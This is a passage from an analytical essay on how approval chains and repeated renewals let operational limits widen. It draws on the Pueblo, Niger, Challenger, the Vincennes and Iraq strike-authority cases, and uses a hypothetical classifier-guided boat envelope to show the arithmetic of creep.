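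Otis Pike, the congressman who led a later House inquiry, said that no member of the Joint Chiefs received the message. Staff redirected it to Sharp's headquarters, where it got no further than his staff. Hyland read it only after the capture. In NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, he says that it would have made no difference to his recommendation. Mobley, however, thinks that the same facts, better presented, would probably have stopped the mission or at least forced the military to reconsider a rating that it had "rapidly rubber-stamped."

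Hyland was defending his own decision, while Mobley writes with hindsight. The experience of the Banner, the Pueblo's sister ship, gives Hyland some support. In early 1967 the NSA sent a similar caution about a Banner patrol to the Joint Chiefs and many Navy commands. The Navy went ahead, and the ship returned safely. Mobley writes that North Korea did not react to the Banner at all, while NSA's *The TRS Program Part II* describes harassment that did not stop its work on the same route. On either account, a widely distributed warning had not changed the Navy's plans, and the ship's safe return made the next warning easier to discount.

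### What the inquiries concluded

Six days after the capture, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson that the mission was "approved properly" but "poorly conceived." He said he felt personally responsible because he or his deputy approved every such mission. He also described the process as relatively routine.

A Navy court of inquiry recommended courts-martial for the Pueblo's captain and the officer in charge of its intelligence detachment. It also recommended a reprimand for Rear Admiral Johnson, whom it accused of failing to anticipate the emergency. In May 1969 the Secretary of the Navy, John Chafee, dismissed all the charges. He pointed out that the accusation against Johnson also applied, in varying degrees, to Johnson's superiors. They had all trusted that other states would respect a ship on the high seas, a premise "assumed at every level of responsibility."

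Pike's subcommittee criticized the "multiple layers of command," mainly for making the military too slow in an emergency. Chafee's explanation is more relevant to the approvals. Seven people or groups agreed to the mission, but six of them relied on a premise passed up from below. The mission also failed even though the Pueblo stayed inside its envelope. The NSA's director testified that signals intelligence gave no sign that the ship had ever entered North Korean waters.

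### When the committee did intervene

The 303 Committee had once been more active. It was called the Special Group until June 1964, and the minutes of the Special Group (1964) describe two January meetings at which members scrutinized a monthly schedule.

On 2 January Alexis Johnson of the State Department brought a paper on his department's concerns about the schedule. The department objected to pairs of aircraft working the same area, flights too close to Soviet territory, and sudden changes of altitude or route while Soviet radar operators were watching. Johnson named 14 flights that needed more study. The group held those 14 and approved the rest of the Center's schedule. It asked for agreement by its next meeting on whether the 14 flights were necessary and whether crews could fly them without a provocative change of pattern.

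A week later the group let 11 of the 14 go ahead unchanged. It cancelled one, Operation Cliff, and amended another. It also moved the track of a flight called Calvin to keep the aircraft at least 25 nautical miles from the Latvian coast, instead of 20. A refusal rate would have counted the cancellation but not the two changes.

Johnson was just as demanding about a plan to sabotage an oil refinery in Cuba. He said he could not judge its importance without an analysis of how destroying the refinery would affect Cuba's petroleum production and economy. The group deferred the plan, asked for the analysis, and rejected the plan the following week.

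The holidays don't seem to explain the weaker review in December 1967, because officials in 1964 also had to review a schedule over the New Year. The State Department dated its 1964 paper 30 December, and the CIA's director sent his deputy to the meeting on 2 January.

A better explanation is that someone outside the requesting chain had read the individual entries beforehand and put his objections in writing. Johnson's department had its own staff and had reason for concern, since diplomats would have to deal with Soviet protests. He named particular flights, so the group could hold them without delaying the whole schedule. The group also set a date for the answer, so nobody could say he was blocking reconnaissance indefinitely.

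In December 1967 the State Department and the NSA both had representatives at the Joint Reconnaissance Center, so a lack of representation was not the problem. The NSA's doubts reached the Center only on the day that the deputies, Nitze and the 303 Committee gave their approval, and the NSA wrote in its message that it was not criticizing the mission. The Joint Chiefs did not send their own approval until several days later, which left time to hold one ship back, but nobody had asked for a delay.

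The minutes don't prove that the 1964 changes made the flights safer. An official can alter a limit without dealing with the danger it is meant to guard against. Mobley describes a later case in which American commanders responded to unusual North Korean air activity by keeping reconnaissance aircraft 50 miles from the coast instead of 40. In April 1969 a North Korean fighter shot down one of these aircraft about 80 miles out, killing all 31 people aboard. Calvin's extra five miles may have been a sensible precaution or just a compromise between departments.

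At the meeting on 9 January, CIA director John McCone raised a different matter, the increasing number of flights the Center was authorizing. Someone could have found every flight acceptable and still worried about the total. Colonel Ralph Steakley, who presented the Center's schedules, replied that each reconnaissance aircraft needed supporting flights and that these accounted for much of the increase. He also mentioned a review that might reduce the schedule over Cuba. The minutes list no decision in response. McCone had to rely on the officer presenting the schedule for an explanation, and he apparently brought no analysis of his own.

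By spring the group was approving the schedule without recorded discussion. On 30 April it spent 35 minutes on the coming Chilean election and 25 on a briefing about Cuba, but the minutes cover its approval of the May reconnaissance schedule in one sentence. The May flights may have been uncontroversial, or the secretary may have left out a discussion. But the group had much the same powers and membership as in January, which suggests that its scrutiny depended heavily on whether a member arrived with a prepared objection.

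### The plan for Tongo Tongo

The people who approved the Pueblo's mission shared a questionable judgment about its risk, but they knew what the ship was going to do. In Niger in 2017, senior officers did not have an accurate description of the mission.

On 4 October 2017 a large enemy force ambushed an American special forces team and its Nigerien partners near the village of Tongo Tongo, killing four Americans and four Nigeriens. U.S. Africa Command's *Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings*, which drew on interviews with 143 witnesses, describes six levels of command. A captain led the team at Ouallam. The levels above him were a company-level headquarters in Niamey, a battalion-level one in Chad under a lieutenant colonel, a colonel's headquarters in Germany, the special operations headquarters for Africa, and Africa Command itself.

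Before a mission, the team had to submit a concept of operations, a document describing its plans, so that the right commander could approve it. U.S. Africa Command's *Executive Summary (EXSUM) of Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings* concludes that the team's commander and the company-level commander wrongly described the mission that began on 3 October. Its actual purpose was to find a key member of an Islamic State group and capture him if possible. The company-level commander approved the plan because he mistakenly believed he had the authority. He was an acting commander and, like the team's commander, a captain. No officer senior to him knew the mission's actual purpose.

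If the plan had described the mission accurately, it would have gone to the lieutenant colonel in Chad. The four higher headquarters contributed no judgment on the real mission because nobody there knew about it.

The investigators also confirmed that officers relied on template plans, "cut and paste from previous CONOPS" (concepts of operations). In the summary, they criticized this copying as a general practice, not specifically in the plan for 3 October. They also found contradictory tables of who could approve which missions, careless quality control, and poor notification of the special operations headquarters. They called the whole process, from drafting to notification, "pro-forma."

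Copying is sometimes reasonable, since a standard paragraph on medical evacuation may be better than one a tired captain writes overnight. But a reviewer can't tell which sentences someone wrote for this mission and which they copied from the last one, and is likely to skim familiar wording.

The team did not find its target near the village of Tiloa, but surveillance aircraft later located him near the Malian border. The lieutenant colonel in Chad, who still didn't know the purpose of the first mission, ordered a raid. A second American team from Arlit was to be the main force, with the Ouallam team in support. When bad weather forced the Arlit team to turn back, the lieutenant colonel ordered the Ouallam team to go without it. The target had already left. On the way home the convoy stopped for water at Tongo Tongo, and the enemy attacked as it drove out.

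A commentary in SOFREP, a military news site, objects that the misleading plan cannot explain the ambush, because headquarters had ordered a different mission in between. This is a fair criticism of anyone who blames only the team. The investigators found no single failure that accounted for the deaths. Gen. Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command, acknowledged confusion about approvals. The War Zone's *The U.S. Military's Niger Ambush Investigation Raises More Questions Than It Answers* quotes him as saying that misdescribing the mission was not standard practice.

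The misleading plan still mattered because it gave the lieutenant colonel a false idea of the team's original mission when he assigned it a new one. His own decision also shows that approval by the right person is not always enough. The investigators found that he had the authority to order the raid and stayed in touch with his superiors. But he had planned for two teams to carry it out, and once the Arlit team dropped out, the supporting force had to do the whole job. That was a substantially different mission, and it needed to be reassessed even though it did not require higher approval.

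### Why signers depend on one another

A shared summary can make careful people miss the same thing. Suppose the summary omits the defect in 20 per cent of defective envelopes, so nobody who relies on it can notice. In the other 80 per cent, each official misses the defect 12.5 per cent of the time. Each official then misses 30 per cent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), as in the first example. But all three miss about 20.2 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), instead of 2.7 per cent. Adding a hundred more signers would not bring the figure below 20 per cent. Similarly, the higher headquarters in the Niger case could not object to a manhunt that the plan did not mention.

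Rank also discourages disagreement, because a staff officer who questions a rating that an admiral has endorsed may have to work for that admiral later. Even people outside the chain of command can feel this pressure. The NSA's own history, as Mobley reports it, concludes that the agency could hardly have done more about the Pueblo without risking an accusation of "meddling in Navy affairs."

Deference can also be rational. Sharp had reason to think that an admiral based in Japan knew more about the waters off Korea than he did. An earlier signature is also evidence that an envelope is sound. Suppose 10 in every 100 envelopes are defective, and the first official approves all 90 sound ones and three of the defective ones. Only 3 of the 93 he approves, or 3.2 per cent, are defective. If a second official checks those 93 independently and is just as accurate, the defective share of the envelopes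 both approve falls to about 1 per cent.

A third official who sees both signatures therefore expects to find almost nothing wrong, and the visual search experiments suggest that people who expect to find nothing look less thoroughly. Her confidence is justified only if both colleagues really checked, and she can't tell that from the signatures. If the second just followed the first, 3.2 per cent of the envelopes on her desk are still defective, about three times as many as she thinks.

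Divided responsibility gives each official another reason to check less carefully, because someone else may catch the mistake. This effect alone would have to be large to make extra signatures useless. If one official signing alone misses 30 per cent of defects, three independent officials would each have to miss about 67 per cent before they did no better together. Reduced effort does more damage when the officials also share a summary or defer to whoever signed first, because independent checks no longer make up for it.

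A headquarters can also divide responsibility by subject, as the fleet commander's does among a lawyer, an intelligence officer and an operations officer. This is a sensible use of expertise, but the three signatures aren't three checks of the same thing. If the box crosses a ferry route, perhaps only the intelligence officer would look for it, and the chance of missing it is back to 30 per cent. If he assumes the lawyer has considered civilian traffic, nobody checks at all. Before she counts the signatures, the fleet commander needs to know what each person examined and where the information came from.

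## How limits widen over repeated approvals

If all of her officers compared the new envelope with the last one, the fleet commander may miss a slow change even when she knows what each of them examined. A few ordinary renewal habits are enough to produce envelope creep.

When the boats' first 72 hours run out, the task group's staff edits the old document. The lawyer and the commander have already accepted its limits, so those limits become the starting point and the discussion is about the changes. An officer who doubts the original box has to reopen a matter that everyone else considers settled.

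The staff asks for slightly wider limits, usually for a good reason, such as a contact that escaped past the eastern edge. It also points out, correctly, that the boats have operated for three days without harming a civilian, which looks like proof that the envelope is safe.

The reports that reach the staff also cover missed threats more fully than near attacks on civilians. If a boat follows a missile craft to the edge of the box and turns back, people at headquarters watch the target get away and write about it. If the classifier scores a fishing boat at 89 and the boats attack at 90, the only record is a log entry that nobody has asked to see, even though the boats might have killed the crew had the score been one point higher. How strong this imbalance is in real commands is unknown. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a management professor who writes on AI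 governance, argues that armed forces must decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. If renewals respond mainly to missed threats, that balance shifts a little with each renewal without anyone having decided to shift it.

Finally, none of the commander's advisers is expected to propose tighter limits, though any of them may object to wider ones. The operations staff wants the mission to succeed, the lawyer says whether the limits are lawful, and the intelligence officer reports on the enemy. A strict commander can't fully make up for this by refusing requests. If the staff asks for 10 per cent more area at each of twelve renewals and she rejects half of the requests, the area still grows by 77 per cent.

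### The arithmetic of twelve renewals

If she approves all twelve, the box more than triples in 36 days.

| Renewal | Area (square nautical miles) | Change from the last version | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,400 | – | – |
| 1st | 2,640 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 2,904 | 10% | 21% |
| 6th | 4,252 | 10% | 77% |
| 12th | about 7,530 | 10% | 214% |

If each renewal enlarges the approved area by 10 per cent, a reviewer who objects only to growth of more than 15 per cent since the last version never objects. Another reviewer may be no more attentive and read the same documents, but by measuring growth from the original, will object at the second renewal, when the area is 21 per cent larger. The objection needn't stop the mission, since the staff may have evidence that justifies the increase, but somebody has to ask for that evidence.

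Growth is faster when several limits widen together. Suppose that each renewal enlarges the area by 10 per cent and the period by 5 per cent, and that small changes to the target description raise the rate of false matches by 5 per cent. After twelve renewals, the period has grown from 72 hours to about 129, and the rate of false matches has risen from one in 200 to about one in 111. If civilian traffic rises in proportion to area and time, the boats will meet about 564 civilian vessels per mission instead of 100. The expected number of false matches per mission, before any other safeguard, rises from 0.5 to about 5.

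No limit changed by more than 10 per cent at any renewal, so a reviewer who compares each one with the last version finds no change above her threshold. But the expected number of false matches rises by 21 per cent at each renewal. If the staff calculated that increase, even a reviewer who looked only at the last version would object at the first renewal.

Supervision during the mission has the same weakness. Santoro wants operators to watch for patterns of engagement that drift from "expected parameters." If the operators take their expectations from the current envelope, the thirteenth mission will look normal to them.

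### Challenger and the elastic waistband

The best-known account of this kind of process is sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The book popularized her phrase "the normalization of deviance", which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains as the process by which departures from a norm become ingrained in an organization.

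The designers of the space shuttle's booster joints had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When engineers first found erosion, they concluded that the joints could tolerate it and let the shuttle fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, calls such a decision a turning point. Afterwards, engineers took further erosion as a sign that the joints were behaving as predicted. They added worse damage to their record of what the shuttle had survived, which the report compares to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger deviations.

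Engineers nearly recognized the danger after a launch in January 1985. The shuttle had spent three unusually cold nights on the pad, and gas burned past the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one. The engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected erosion, but the work had low priority because the secondary ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return. The cold returned a year later, and on the eve of Challenger's launch they still had no test data on its effect.

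Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the people making these decisions saw little cause for alarm. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. An exceptionally bad result seemed too unusual to happen again. Once erosion was common, its frequency reassured them. NASA held a four-level review before each launch that was adversarial and open to all, but the upper levels depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis, and the reviewers ended up ratifying the pattern.

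They also treated past success as evidence of safety. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning. As Hackaday's *Books You Should Read* (2017) summarizes it, NASA thought it was safe to accept a risk again because it had flown with the same risk before and nothing had failed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. By the formula used earlier for Rumsfeld's fifty approvals, 24 successes rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 12 per cent per launch, so those flights could not show that the shuttle was safe enough to carry a crew.

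The same thing happened with insulating foam, which fell off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the spacecraft on flight after flight. In October 2002 a large piece damaged part of a booster. Managers set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight in January 2003. When Columbia launched, foam struck its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

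Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, so its report isn't independent confirmation of her theory. The Challenger and Columbia accidents show that intelligent people following a formal procedure can stretch a limit for years, but not how often this leads to harm, because an organization that accepts an anomaly and turns out to be right gets no inquiry. In Retro Report's television documentary *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk" although the worst erosion had not yet caused a failure.

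Erosion on the shuttle exceeded NASA's limit without anyone requesting it, and managers revised the limit afterward. But a staff that wants a larger box for the boats has to ask the fleet commander beforehand, so she has a clear chance to refuse.

### When practice moves and the document doesn't

Sometimes a limit widens without anyone requesting it. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. According to GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, the pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. An American radar aircraft was airborne to provide warning and control for both the fighters and the helicopters.

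Scott Snook, an Army officer and scholar, explained the shootdown as a result of practical drift, which he defined as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*). The helicopters were using an identification code meant for flights outside the zone, and their radios were not on the fighters' frequency. Army crews had got used to flying this way, and nobody had corrected them. In Snook's account, each group had adapted the rules to its own work, which did little harm while the groups operated separately. When the fighters met the helicopters, people depended on one another to follow procedures that some no longer followed.

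Official confidence remained high. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* opens with a 1993 statement by Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall that flying missions in support of UN peacekeeping had not required special training programs and that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient."

Practical drift could widen the boats' envelope without changing its wording. Engineers might lower the classifier's threshold from 95 to 90 because the boats were missing too many contacts. Operators might start treating a contact just outside the line as inside it. A reviewer who compared the thirteenth document with the first would find no difference. The staff might then write the looser practice into the next renewal and honestly describe the change as bringing the document up to date. The commander would see it as a correction to the paperwork and would not consider that it widened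 the permission.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He described an organization as working within three boundaries. It goes broke if it crosses the first, gives its people more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so both move the organization towards the accident boundary unless something counteracts them.

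Rasmussen's cases included the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had decided the ship's design, loading, timetable and crew work. Each decision made sense within that person's job, but none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen added that several layers of protection can hide the boundary, because losing one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

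Rasmussen's model applies directly to the boats. If the classifier starts to mistake more trawlers for missile craft, the rule against attacking when another vessel is within a mile may prevent any attack for weeks. The staff would see missions without attacks and might ask to reduce the distance to half a mile. The model explains why people move towards the boundary, but it can't be used to calculate how near they are or how fast they are moving.

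### Do people fail to notice gradual change?

Vaughan, Snook and Rasmussen drew their conclusions from accidents. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported experiments that seemed to isolate the effect of gradual change on someone who approves other people's claims.

In one study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, they saw an estimate of the contents and could approve it by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups judged identical estimates in rounds 11 to 16. Participants approved 52 per cent of these after the gradual rise and 24 per cent after the jump.

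The payments complicate this result. An approver earned 4 per cent of any estimate she signed, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate. A computer checked one in ten estimates, and she lost $5 if the estimate was too far off, so signing a false one cost her 50 cents on average. She therefore gained about 6 cents by signing a false $14 estimate, and some participants may have done so knowingly. Gino and Bazerman changed the payments in later studies to deal with this.

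| Study | Participants | Payment | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of approved estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 of 148 | Share of approved estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | the other 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

After twelve rounds, the second study also asked participants for their own estimates of how much was in the jars. Those who had seen the gradual rise gave an average of $11.14, and those who had seen the jump gave $10.23. On these figures, the gradual rise had shifted people's own sense of what was in the jar, though not all the way to $14.

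However, there are strong reasons not to rely on any of this. Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers on a website called Many Co-Authors. In a February 2025 statement there, Max Bazerman wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. On their blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, announced evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. She has denied falsifying data. Harvard dismissed her in May 2025.

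Other experiments don't fill the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a study by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved maths problems for money. Some could earn a little more in each round, some could earn nothing until the last round, when the rate rose to $2.50 per problem, and some could earn $2.50 throughout. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, the researchers found that people were more likely to act unethically when the temptation grew gradually than when it was large and sudden. But the study measured people's own cheating, so the result is more relevant to a staff that drafts requests than to a commander who reviews them. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* includes a study closer to the commander's position, in which auditors evaluated executives' decisions. Whether those decisions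 had followed a slippery slope made no difference to the auditors.

It is therefore uncertain whether approvers are worse at noticing gradual change than sudden change, but the renewal arithmetic is the same either way. A commander who notices and remembers every 10 per cent increase will still let the box triple if she judges each request only against the last.

### When widening is learning

An officer on the task group's staff could object that this argument faults the staff for learning from experience. The first envelope was a cautious guess, made before anyone had seen the boats at work. After twelve missions the staff knows more, and it would be strange if the limits never changed. Nobody calls it creep when new pilots and surgeons get more freedom as they prove themselves.

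The objection is right in principle, but twelve missions are a small sample. If none of them had a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent per mission at 95 per cent confidence. Twelve missions without one are less than three times as likely at a rate of 2 per cent as at 10 per cent. The missions also took place in smaller boxes than the one the staff now wants. If the risk rises in proportion to the area, the chance of a serious incident on the thirteenth mission could be as high as about 36 per cent.

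At the original estimate of 0.5 false matches per mission, about 39 per cent of missions would have at least one. If every false match led to an attack, twelve missions in a row without an attack would be very unlikely. Either the classifier is better than the staff assumed, or something else, such as the one-mile rule, has been preventing attacks. The staff needs to find out which, because a better classifier might justify a larger box, but if the one-mile rule has been preventing attacks, that is a reason to keep it unchanged.

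One question that helps to separate learning from creep is whether the request cites evidence for the change it asks for. If the staff wants to extend the box five miles further east, a surveillance report that missile craft have moved there supports the request, but a statement that the boats have performed well does not. The evidence also has to support the total change. If the staff cites the same report at four renewals in a row, each request looks justified, but the box has been enlarged four times in response to one enemy movement.

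Approvers can also ask whether the evidence could have counted against a larger box. Suppose the staff would ask for a larger box after a quiet mission, because the boats had proved safe, and also after a busy one, because too many targets had escaped. Its request is then no evidence that a larger box is wise. NASA had plenty of evidence about the O-rings, but its engineers treated an undamaged joint as a success and a damaged one as within experience. The staff could instead have experts check the boats' recordings of every vessel they met. If only the area grew, the boats would meet about 2,140 civilian vessels over the twelve missions, and at an error rate of one in 200 the experts should find about 11 false matches. Finding only two would be a good reason to trust the classifier more, while finding twenty would support shrinking the box.

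The last question is whether anyone has ever narrowed the envelope. Traffic, weather and the enemy's movements change in both directions, so limits based on the evidence should sometimes shrink. An envelope can keep growing for good reason, since an enemy might retreat steadily for a month and the boats might follow. But the staff should be able to say what would have led it to request narrower limits. It should do this for each limit, because strictness about one can hide drift in another. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, to repair faults it recognized as clear threats, such as cracks in a fuel duct, while it continued to accept damage from erosion and foam.

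## What happened to rules of engagement and delegated strike authority

The history of rules of engagement is a fair test of envelope creep, because commanders and presidents have tightened these rules as well as loosened them. But the public record is incomplete, because governments keep most of the texts secret and outsiders usually learn of a change from an inquiry, a leak or a lawsuit.

### The Persian Gulf, 1987–88

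On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 American sailors. The rules in force did not require the captain to wait until his ship was hit before defending it. The U.S. Navy (2018) released its investigation with long passages blacked out, but the surviving text includes the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack" and shows that captains were responsible for taking all possible measures to protect their ships.

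The crew did not use this authority. About six minutes before the first missile hit, a sailor tracking the fighter asked to send it a standard warning, and the officer in charge of the watch told him to wait. The weapons control position was empty when the fighter began its attack run, and the ship sent its first warning only after the first missile was in the air. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used it properly.

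A few days after the attack, Admiral Bernsen, the American commander in the Gulf, said that the rules remained unchanged, according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). By 12 June, when Sharp submitted his report, the military had modified them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later called the revision a clarification. It emphasized that captains did not have to be shot at before responding.

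Sharp's evidence suggested that the crew was inattentive, not that the rules restricted the captain too much. Clarifying the rules might still have been sensible, because the watch officer did hesitate, and officers who know they may fire can still doubt that their superiors want them to. Nobody outside the military can tell how much the permission itself changed, because the censors removed most of both versions of the rules.

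The next change let the Navy defend more ships. In October 1987 commanders could protect only ships registered in the United States, which mostly meant 11 Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. Shipping firms complained bitterly, and critics in Congress predicted that Iran would exploit the gap, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. On 29 April 1988 President Reagan authorized captains to answer distress calls from neutral tankers under attack nearby. Until then the Navy had to ignore such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*.

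Nine weeks later, on 3 July, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported that Iranian gunboats were preparing to attack a merchant ship, and a commander sent the cruiser USS Vincennes to investigate. The gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and the two American ships opened fire on the boats. Four minutes after the cruiser began shooting, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighter jets, and headed towards the fight. The Vincennes shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard.

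Both changes probably contributed to the shootdown. The rule on neutral shipping helped bring the Vincennes into a fight that began with threats to merchant ships. Under the guidance issued after the Stark attack, the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, did not have to wait to be attacked. But neither change made the shootdown inevitable. The gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter after it went north to watch them, and even the rules in force before the Stark attack let commanders defend their own aircraft. The Vincennes had also left its area. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the cruiser had been inside Iranian waters.

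The cruiser's crew first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile." Like the change from weapons tight to weapons free, this label put the burden of proof on the aircraft. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe writes that Rogers would have had to treat the contact as a threat even if nobody had called it an F-14 fighter. Yet airlines had scheduled ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, and the investigators list eight F-14 patrols from there in the previous eight days. On those numbers alone, a departing aircraft was about ten times as likely to be one of the scheduled flights as an F-14. The label didn't reflect those odds, although the gunfight and the aircraft's course made an attack more likely than usual.

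Rogers did ask his headquarters for approval, reporting that an F-14 was closing on him and that he would engage it at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. Headquarters agreed, provided that he warned the aircraft first. Its approval therefore relied on the ship's mistaken identification, just as several approvals in the Pueblo case had relied on an initial mistake. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles and kept sending warnings, and the crew took the aircraft's silence as a further sign of hostility. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that only one of the warnings was clear enough that the pilot could not have thought it was meant for someone else. Another ship sent that warning 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired.

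After the attack on the Stark, the military revised the rules, and the ship's captain and weapons officer resigned. After a Navy cruiser shot down the airliner, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for the cruisers' display operators and changes to the displays, but no disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The two captains made very different mistakes, since the Stark's captain neglected a threat and the cruiser's captain misjudged one during a battle. Even so, other captains could reasonably have concluded that waiting was more dangerous to their careers than firing.

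### Did the cruiser's system recognize an airliner?

The official investigation does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could identify aircraft types, and that people had to identify the aircraft themselves.

Aegis collected accurate data. Its recordings show an aircraft that climbed steadily, stayed inside a commercial air corridor and transmitted on Mode III, an identification signal that airliners use. This was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. Crowe thought the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

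The F-14 label came from a different signal. An operator querying the aircraft with a separate device picked up a Mode II signal, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed the device at the Bandar Abbas area, and its range setting didn't follow the airliner as it moved away. Nobody could verify where the signal came from. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it had plausibly come from a military aircraft on the ground and been carried unusually far by the weather. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor then checked the published flight schedule and missed the airliner. The room was dark, the flight was late, and the airports at either end were in different time zones.

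Later, another sailor called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same information in front of him but passed on the warning without looking. He said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Crist thought this last report might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it made much difference with so little time left.

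So the crew believed one another instead of checking the data. The software never made an identification, so they had no machine conclusion to distrust, and the case does not show that crews should defer to their software. The equipment was also partly at fault. Operators had to adjust the range setting by hand, and the large displays that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time.

### The air war on the Islamic State

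The American-led air campaign against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, began in August 2014 under tight limits. Officers soon located seven of the group's headquarters buildings in the Syrian city of Raqqa but did not bomb them because civilians were too close.

In autumn 2015 the Pentagon gave Lt. Gen. Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign against the Islamic State, more authority over strikes that might kill civilians. Until then, his superiors at Central Command had decided the riskier ones. Six unnamed defence officials told Military Times in 2016 that commanders could now accept up to 10 civilian deaths in several areas. Before the change, commanders had accepted them only in very limited cases. The officials explained that targets could disappear while commanders waited for approval. Defense Secretary Ash Carter had announced a more aggressive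 strategy in October 2015.

Some of these permissions might cover only a single city block for a few hours. The White House still had to approve the riskiest missions.

These limits can be set beside earlier ones, including the threshold that sent strikes to Rumsfeld in 2003.

| Campaign | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | About 30, above which Rumsfeld had to approve |
| Iraq, from 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets |
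| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 |
| Iraq and Syria, until autumn 2015 | Accepted only in very limited cases |
| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in several areas |

In these figures, the limits fell over about a decade and then rose again within one campaign, when Washington wanted faster results. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different wars and don't all measure quite the same thing.

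In December 2016, while President Obama was still in office, Central Command let MacFarland's successor, Lt. Gen. Stephen Townsend, delegate approval of certain strikes to subordinates. His spokesman, Col. Joseph Scrocca, said the change was meant to provide more agile support to Iraqi troops, who were then fighting to retake Mosul. He said it in no way reflected a lower tolerance for civilian casualties. A coalition officer and an Iraqi officer still had to approve every strike, according to The Cipher Brief.

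On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in al-Jadidah, a district of west Mosul, aiming at two snipers on the roof. Central Command's investigation, published that May, found that the strike had killed at least 105 civilians. The investigators concluded that the bomb set off explosives the Islamic State had placed inside, and that the officer who approved the strike didn't know civilians were sheltering there.

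In late March, Townsend had already called the new rules "relatively minor adjustments" and said they had not caused the recent deaths, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. He blamed dense streets, prepared defences and an enemy that used civilians as shields. Sarah Margon of Human Rights Watch disagreed. She told the Los Angeles Times that more coalition troops could now call in strikes without clearing them with the leader of a strike cell, the team that checks and directs strikes. This meant fewer Americans were looking at each target, which she thought could explain the rise in deaths.

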